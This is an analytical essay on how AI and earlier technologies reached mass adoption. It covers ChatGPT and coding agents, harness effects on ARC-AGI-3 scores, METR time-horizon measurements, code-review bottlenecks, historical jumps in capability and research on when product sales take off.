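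OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the earlier words are and draws more information from the relevant ones. In "Sasson built a camera and tested it", this lets the network connect "it" with the camera. During training, a transformer can process all the words in a passage at once, so it makes good use of graphics chips.

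OpenAI trained its transformers on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. A network trained only this way tends to continue the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI therefore paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. It trained a second network to predict the rankings, then adjusted the first to produce answers that the second rated highly. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with this feedback to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights.

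Companies were already selling products made from these parts. Software developers could pay to use OpenAI's models, including ones trained on human feedback. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, launched in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). ChatGPT added a free web page where anyone could type a question and ask follow-ups.

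A free web page wasn't enough on its own to produce mass adoption. Meta opened a free chat page to Americans in August 2022, but its model, BlenderBot 3, was worse than ChatGPT's despite being about as large as GPT-3, and the page had nothing like ChatGPT's effect. A good model without a free page hadn't been enough either. These two comparisons can't rule out luck or publicity, but they fit the weakest-part model, in which the last part gets the credit but is useless without the others. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", which doesn't suggest that it expected a mass product.

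OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The number doubled about every eight months until October 2025. Growth then slowed to a rate that would have taken more than two years to double it again. In February 2026, about one person in nine worldwide was using ChatGPT each week.

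The camera in the earlier price example gained buyers as its price fell, but everyone who sees any benefit in a free product is willing to adopt it immediately. Its growth therefore depends on how quickly people hear about it and find a use for it. Mansfield's model, in which news of an innovation spreads like an infection, thus describes ChatGPT's first year better than a falling price does. It describes the later years less well, because OpenAI kept replacing the underlying language model, and some people who had found the 2022 version useless probably came back for a better one.

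### What coding agents needed

Demirer and colleagues describe three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete tools, such as the first Copilot, suggest the next few lines. From early 2025, developers could give an agent a task in ordinary language and watch it edit files and run programs. Other agents work unattended. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced one that developers can assign to a problem as they would a colleague. It notifies them when it has a proposed solution.

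An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file. Software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished. The model therefore has to be able to use tools, take a lot of text into account at once (a long *context*), and plan. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and other companies soon released similar models.

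Small improvements in reliability can make a large difference to such a loop. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while one at 99.5% finishes 78%. A user may see no point in the first model, because most of its results have to be checked and repaired, but use the second every day. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes by running the program, so they are less fragile than this arithmetic suggests.

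Being able to run the program is also part of why agents succeeded in software first. Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and a computer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way in other kinds of work.

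Programmers had meanwhile built, for their own use, most of the other things an agent needs, including automatic tests and version control, which records every change so that anyone can undo it. An agent's mistake therefore does less harm in software than it would in a hospital. These complements were already available for free, as the web was for the iPhone.

### The same model with two harnesses

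ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the context.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of losing it.

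| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with good memory and no reasoning effort than with poor memory and maximum effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. In terms of the weakest-part model, memory was limiting the system. More reasoning made up for only part of the memory shortage in the standard harness and made almost no difference when memory was good, though scores so close to 100% left little room to improve.

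OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious motive to blame the test, but the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 then measured the effect itself with Astra and found an even larger gap.

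News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing the harness added another 37. The model mattered more, and a good harness could not have made up for a weak model. ARC Prize regards Astra as a step change in capability but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

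These scores show that a system's measured capability can depend heavily on a complement. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already used the settings that the official test left out, so a forecaster who relied on Sol's official score would have underestimated what its customers had. Relying on Kodak's best laboratory sensors would have led to the opposite error, expecting consumer cameras too soon, because those sensors were years ahead of anything a family could buy.

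### Measuring longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

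The horizon has grown quickly but fairly steadily, doubling about every four months in recent years, or eightfold in a year. This resembles the constant improvement of part C in the worked example more than a sudden jump. Even with no change in the trend, a user whose jobs take four hours would have found one year's models hopeless and the next year's quite useful.

By 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. In May it called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Adding harder tasks is expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new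 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR published a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the report's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites press coverage of the update and reports that the latest models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. He reports that this task length doubles every 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year.

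METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Judgment may therefore be the main limit on what models can do in many jobs, and a model's time horizon on tasks with a clear right answer gives little warning of when it will be good enough for those jobs.

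OpenAI's data from its own researchers also look less impressive than the time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

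In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long.

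Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that METR times generally skilled programmers, and that an expert who already knows the subject could be up to ten times faster. Such an expert could do a 40-hour week of work in as little as four hours, which is close to the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time. So the two sources disagree more about what agents can do reliably than about what they can sometimes do. Reliability matters for adoption because people have to spend time checking results they can't trust.

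The growth rates are also hard to compare. In October OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by this measure the horizon more than doubled in seven months. At METR's rate, it would have nearly quadrupled. OpenAI's task-length categories are too broad to show which figure is closer to the real increase.

METR also examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

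### Who uses AI, and for how much of the work?

Adoption figures for AI vary greatly depending on what is counted. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes to an unchanged question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that rate of 6 percentage points a year continued, half of firms would be using AI in about five more years. The electric motor's share of factory power grew less than half as fast, but that share measured how much work motors did, whereas a firm can answer yes after buying one AI subscription.

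Software companies are much further along in adopting AI. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Both companies sell AI for programming, and each decides for itself what counts as AI-written code.

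An independent estimate is lower but older. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-generated code and applied it to more than 30 million changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) by US developers working in the programming language Python. Unattended agents had barely arrived when these data were collected, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026. But it suggests that Google was not far ahead of other American programmers in the autocomplete period.

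### More code than software

Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They submit a finished change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. From time to time they package the program as a release for users. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier.

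| Stage of production | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at almost every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in the three months after release had not grown in any of the four marketplaces. Either the additional apps were poor, or users had trouble finding them.

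Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the weakest-part model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as reviewing and deciding what to build. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, only the scarcer input counts, as in the strict weakest-part rule. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the harmonic mean used in the earlier worked example, and an elasticity of 1 corresponds to multiplying the parts together. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which places software production between the strict rule and the harmonic mean.

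With this value, even unlimited code would help only so much. Let θ be the weight of the previous stage's output, meaning the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. If that input becomes A times as large and the human work stays the same, output grows by a factor of

G = [θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3).

If θ is one half, output rises by 24% when A is 2.8 and by only 26% when A is infinite. At 2.8, then, almost all the benefit of faster coding has already been realized, and the next improvement has to come from faster review or better decisions about what to build. This also explains why a modest tool near the end of the process can raise final output more than a much more powerful one at the beginning.

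The estimates have limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people often try a new tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched adopters with equally active developers to reduce this problem. They could not measure the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of all software. Some projects begun with the newest agents may also not have been released yet.

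*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The monthly average per engineer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal in ten months.

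Hardly anything happened when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing for months as they used it more. The models were improving at the same time, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use. Their main estimate, which removes changes that affected everybody in a given month, is that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that might be due to chance, though these methods tend to understate gains that build up slowly. The company was unusually well suited to AI, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

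Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Electric motors likewise helped most in factories designed for them. Replacing an old program is expensive even when AI writes the new one, because other systems rely on how the old one behaves.

Work piled up at code review. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. As Rosenberg would have expected, engineers worked on the bottleneck. The share of pull requests that AI tools checked rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests a month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

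This may have been a sensible way to remove a constraint. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and the share that passed review hardly fell. But lenient reviewing could also keep that share high, and some faults take longer than a few months to appear. He and his colleagues had no data on failures in use or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they could not measure what the additional code accomplished for the company's customers.

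## What the cases share and how common sudden jumps are

Coding agents spread within about two years of their launch, while video calling took more than half a century. The table compares all the cases so far.

| Case | First working version | Start of fast adoption | Last missing part or complement | Did capability jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital camera | 1975 | About 1997 | Unclear: affordable resolution, home computers and the internet all came late | No |
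| Smartphone | 1994 | 2007–2008 | A design that combined the parts well | Probably not |
| Factory electric motors | By 1890 | No clear start; half of factory power by about 1919 | Cheap power and reorganised factories | No |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1945, by one government | Enough fissile material | Yes |
| Video calling | 1964 | 2020 | Enough people willing to be seen | No |
| Virtual reality headsets | 1990s | Not yet | Unknown | No |
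| Image recognition | 2012 | 2013, among researchers | A large set of labelled pictures | Unclear: the earlier record is too short |
| Chat assistants | 2020 (GPT-3) | Late 2022 | A free web page with a good model behind it | Probably not |
| Coding agents | Early 2025 | 2025–2026 | Reliability over many steps | Probably not |

AI Impacts has calculated the size of the jump only for the bomb and AlexNet. The other entries in the last column are judgements based on how steadily the parts improved.

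Fast adoption usually began without a jump in capability. The atomic bomb was a huge jump in capability, but only a few governments have adopted it. Factory motors had neither a jump in capability nor a sudden rise in adoption.

The AI cases look much faster than the rest, partly because of the choice of starting date. The digital camera is counted from Kodak's first attempt in 1975, while image recognition is counted from AlexNet, which came 26 years after researchers had a good way to train neural networks. If we count from 1986 instead, image recognition took longer to catch on than the digital camera.

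For smartphones, factory motors and video calling, the last requirement for mass adoption was one that no trend line covered, so trends in the components gave little more than the earliest date mass adoption could happen.

These cases are also famous because something about them was striking. They can illustrate how a sudden change happens, but to learn how common such changes are, we would need to count jumps across many technologies, including dull ones.

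### Counting jumps in capability

AI Impacts spent about five years on such a count. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from readers, who could earn a cash bounty, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers then looked for historical data. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including building heights and syphilis deaths.

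To measure a jump, they work out how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same progress, then subtract the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. They took five years, so the device is a discontinuity of 95 years. If a measure rises from x₀ to x₁ in t years after growing by r units a year, then

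jump in years = (x₁ − x₀)/r − t.

For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the researchers do the same calculation with logarithms.

The result depends heavily on r. If the measure had been rising by 4 units a year, the same device would be only 45 years early. Subtracting t also means that a breakthrough after a long pause may not count. If the measure had been stuck at 600 for a century before it reached 800, the calculated jump would be zero, though people who had seen no progress all their lives would probably have called the advance sudden.

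Many old records are sparse or erratic, so a point far above the best-guess trend may not be surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts reports the results with and without this judgment.

| Jumps counted | Trends with a jump of over 10 years | Trends with a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 of 38 (39%) |
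| Clear departures from the trend only | 16 of 38 (42%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces all the clear jumps of more than a century's progress to ten events: Egypt's first colossal pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a 1987 superconductor.

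AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these percentages as loose upper bounds on how common jumps are in technology generally. If, for example, the suggested trends came from a pool of 400 similar ones and included every one with a clear jump, the 12 trends with clear jumps would be only 3% of the pool. A smaller bias could make the percentages too low, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

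The chance in any one year is much lower. On average, a trend had 0.001 clear century-sized jumps a year, which makes the chance of one in a given decade about 1%. But such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend. The annual rate is more useful to someone asking about the next few years, and the 14% figure to someone asking how a technology will get from one level to another.

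### How gradual progress can produce a jump

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, and Grace's explanation of the transatlantic flight closely resembles the weakest-part model. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, but its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity.

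Aircraft then gained both speed and range, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts their flight as a jump of 351 years in carrying a military load across the Atlantic.

Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none had the range to qualify for the record. When one finally did, all of that progress showed up in a single day. Convergence can therefore cause a sudden jump even in a measured capability, if the measure includes only products that have passed some other threshold.

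The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by even the shortest route, so the first one to cross had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace thinks someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Other jumps happened because somebody wanted to build something extreme. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose 25 miles, while the highest earlier shot that AI Impacts knows of reached about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, so the jump in altitude brought little military benefit.

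Jumps were generally most common in measures of a single feature. AI Impacts found that trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress, while all its other measures averaged 0.7. Only two of six measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, had any jump. This fits a theory Grace considered for the cost of explosives, that the things people care about most improve in small steps.

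Telecommunications had no jumps of more than ten years' progress, even in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, when optical fibre replaced copper. Rosenberg's figures for a few individual cables therefore make the change look more abrupt than it was.

Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace suggests that a jump may signal more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that someone should check. Part of the link comes from the method, because AI Impacts measures the first points of a new, faster trend against the old rate.

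### A less selective sample

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that others had made for a different purpose, a Wikipedia list of histories that includes candle making, condoms, furniture and radar. He read a little about each of 50 technologies, usually the Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies.

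Sempere did not need numerical data, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts would have had to leave out. But his results depend on one person's judgement after brief reading, and he acknowledges that someone interested in jumps may see too many. Some of his entries also concern use more than capability. For instance, he lists petroleum because it took off around 1850. A critic replied that use of a product rises sharply whenever it replaces something worse, and that it is more relevant to ask whether people's ability to do something, such as heat their homes, jumped.

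Sempere assumed that a more thorough study would confirm a third of his 12 big jumps as large and clear, leaving four, or 8% of the technologies he examined. As a rough check, AI Impacts replied that it had already studied eight of his technologies, including seven he had rated as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three of those seven. That is close to a third, but with only seven cases, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

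The reply also argued that the estimate might be too high for a single technology. A broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, and the whole field counts as having jumped if just one of them does. Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24% of each, though broad fields had more medium-sized jumps.

The true share of technologies with a clear century-sized jump is probably closer to Sempere's 8% than to the 32% from AI Impacts, which deliberately looked for jumps. Neither figure helps much in predicting when a jump will happen. Excluding printing, Sempere found that big jumps came 13 to 163 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if it was older, with an average of 88 years.

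### Choosing the measure

Critics object that anyone can make progress look smooth or jagged by choosing the right measure. In 1858, for example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week. For a short message, AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 2,085 years, one of the largest in the survey. But for a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was still faster, so the cable was no progress by that measure.

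The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years early if ships had been growing by a constant amount or percentage. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted the past better, but it was absurd as a forecast because it implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s.

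AI Impacts tries to limit this freedom. It ignores measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and it reports how many events caused jumps, because one event can affect any number of similar measures. These rules still leave the researchers plenty of discretion.

The objection is convincing against labeling a whole technology as continuous or discontinuous, but it is weaker when someone chooses a measure in advance for a practical reason. An air force planner in 1944 needed to know how much damage one aircraft could do, while a finance ministry cared about the cost of an explosive. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump for the planner, because it was far more powerful for its weight, but it brought no clear jump in cost for the ministry.

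A smooth curve is also useful only to people who can see it at the time. European ships grew larger over centuries, but people on other continents who had never seen the earlier ones had no warning before a large ship arrived. When historians later piece together a gradual trend from archives, they show only that someone could have anticipated the change.

Some critics advise forecasters to ignore past trends and study the underlying science, which works for the atomic bomb but not for the Picturephone. The energy released by splitting a uranium atom was a much better guide to the bomb's power than the history of explosives, but no physical calculation could have predicted how many people would want a Picturephone.

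### What tends to happen around a breakthrough

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, noticed four patterns in the technologies he studied. The first is that early versions are usually poor. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa explains that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to sacrifice everything else. For example, engineers could get a wartime bomber across the ocean by giving up its ability to carry bombs in exchange for range. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber, but crash-landed in Ireland. Kodak's camera and IBM's Simon also fit this pattern, while the atomic bomb is Korzekwa's main exception.

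Progress then often speeds up. The average speed of an Atlantic crossing took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 years with steam, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for over 15 years after the invention of the laser. A crude first version leaves many easy improvements, and makers learn more once people are using it. Computer hardware, however, has improved at a very steady rate through several changes of technology.

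The third pattern is that progress has often accelerated before the famous breakthrough. Before penicillin arrived, doctors had a drug so much better than earlier treatments for infection that people called it the "magic bullet". Korzekwa finds this pattern less striking because most of his examples come from two or three centuries in which many kinds of technology were accelerating.

Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. The team behind the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and the disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers competing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work.

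This last pattern is hard to use for forecasting. Experts also disagreed about video telephones and virtual reality headsets. Disagreement would be a useful sign only if it were more common before successes than before failures, and Korzekwa looked only at technologies that succeeded, so his examples can't show whether it is.

Korzekwa says he did not check the patterns rigorously and that his sample favours candidates for sudden jumps. He thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns were independent and equally likely to be wrong, that would mean about 84% confidence in each.

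### From possible to invented

There may also be a delay between when people could first make something and when somebody makes even a poor version. Brian Potter, a writer on technology, used the AI model Claude to examine whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not. The aeroplane, for example, was not possible until there was an engine powerful enough for its weight. Useful technologies therefore tend to appear quite quickly once they are possible.

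This result fits the weakest-part model. For example, Sasson built his camera within about two years of Fairchild's 100-by-100 sensor. The exceptions may be inventions that need few parts. Marginal Revolution's earlier examples of surprisingly late ideas include experimental economics and randomised clinical trials, which need little special equipment.

But researchers can easily miss a reason for a delay. The Roots of Progress warns that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. Even a minor detail can be crucial, because an invention has to be practical as well as possible. An AI model trained on histories of technology may make the opposite mistake and find a reason for almost any date, since historians write mostly about why things happened when they did.

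Jason Crawford says in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress) that an invention needs a market as well as the technical means to make it. A consumer video telephone, for example, was technically possible by the late 1970s but had almost no market, so whether it was late depends on whether a researcher counts a market as a requirement. If a researcher does, very few inventions will ever seem late.

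### From launch to sales takeoff

Inventions may appear soon after they become possible, but buyers usually take longer to adopt them. Marketing researchers measure how long a new product takes to reach its sales takeoff, the first sharp and lasting rise in sales. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied new household goods and found that sales rose by more than 400% on average at takeoff. Most marketing textbooks showed a smooth curve, and many of the managers Golder and Tellis spoke to did not know that successful products usually had a distinct takeoff.

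*Take-off Disruption*, a set of course notes on this research, describes a sample of 31 product categories. On average, takeoff came six years after launch, when only 1.7% of potential buyers had the product and the price had fallen since launch. It usually happened when the price was near $1,000, $500 or $100. These round numbers fit the earlier model of clustered price limits, since many people may set the same limit, such as "under $500", and start buying at the same time.

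A study summarised by strategy+business found that the average price had fallen to about 52% of the launch price by the time sales took off. The average price was 5% below the launch price after one year, 27% below it after two, and 50% below it after three to four.

These averages depend on which year counts as the launch. Digital cameras took off sooner than average measured from Apple's 1994 model, but later than average measured from Canon's 1986 model. A takeoff comes years before a new product replaces the old one, as it did with digital cameras.

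It is less clear that falling prices cause takeoffs. Golder and Tellis used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product that hasn't taken off yet will do so in a given year. In its simplest form, the chance in year t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz),

where h₀(t) is the baseline chance, z is a factor such as price, and β is the strength of its effect. Suppose the baseline is 10% a year and a price cut doubles it to 20%. The typical wait then falls from about seven years to just over three. The course notes question the assumption that β is the same for every product.

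Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Take-Off of Product Innovations*, used the same kind of model but reached a different conclusion. They studied 30 innovations that created successful new markets in the United States over 150 years, including sewing machines, antibiotics and CD players. In every market, the number of competing firms rose before sales did, and the arrival of new firms explained the timing better than price. They argue that sales start low because the first versions are primitive, and that new firms improve the product and persuade people that it is worth having. "Price itself is unimportant" in causing a takeoff, Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*

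This conclusion is too strong, because firms also enter a market when they expect sales to rise. Cheaper parts could also attract new firms and lower prices at the same time. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) later acknowledged part of this problem, noting that both earlier studies treated prices and firm entry as outside causes when each might affect the other. They also found large differences between markets. Turbojet engines became more expensive at first because they were improving so much, while relatively few firms entered the early markets for dishwashers and vacuum cleaners. In digital cameras, hundreds of firms entered and prices fell, so that case can't settle the argument.

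Adoption times also vary between countries. According to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, another set of course notes, new products take 6 to 10 years to take off and then grow for another 8 to 10. Sales peak after about 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2010 paper by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. This average is longer partly because it is measured from invention instead of commercial launch, and partly because it includes poor countries that adopted many technologies late.

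An average time to takeoff leaves out products that never took off, such as the Picturephone, so it is a poor forecast for a product that has not yet taken off. Suppose half of new products never take off, and half of the successful ones do so within six years. Out of 100 launches, 25 would take off within six years, 25 would take off later and 50 never would. A product that had not taken off after six years would therefore have a one-in-three chance of ever doing so, even though half of successful products take longer than that.

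## What these cases can and cannot predict about transformative AI

A product with few users may be a year from mass adoption or may never reach it, and its sales can look the same in both cases. This also makes it hard to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it to be far off often point to slow adoption or to tasks that AI still gets wrong. The camera's history suggests that this evidence can be weak, because if AI lacks only one part, it could go on disappointing people until shortly before that part is ready.

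People's disappointment with AI today is weaker evidence that transformative AI is far away the more strictly AI's worst part limits its overall usefulness. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be near or far. If the worst part strictly limits the whole, AI would disappoint people today in either case, so their disappointment leaves the chance that transformative AI is near at 50%. If AI instead becomes more useful whenever any part improves, disappointment today is less likely when transformative AI is near. Suppose the chance of disappointment is 30% if transformative AI is near and 90% if it is far. The forecaster should then lower the chance that it is near to 25%.

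Programmers saw something close to the strict case in late 2025. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who follows AI forecasting, recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that they were rocking his profession. Wiblin thinks the models had become less likely to fail at each step, until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself.

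But this argument only removes a reason to expect a long wait, and the wait may still be long. Someone could have made the same argument for the Picturephone in 1970, half a century before video calling became common, and supporters of virtual reality headsets still make it. To apply it to AI, a forecaster has to know which parts are missing and how fast they are improving.

### Nobody agrees which parts are missing

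Kodak's engineers wanted a picture as good as film's and could name most of the parts a camera would need to take one. AI researchers don't even agree on their goal. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* sorts definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a fault in each. Some depend on AI's effect on the economy, so nobody can tell whether a system qualifies until people have used it. Others require AI to understand or reason as people do, which is hard to observe. Most use test scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful.

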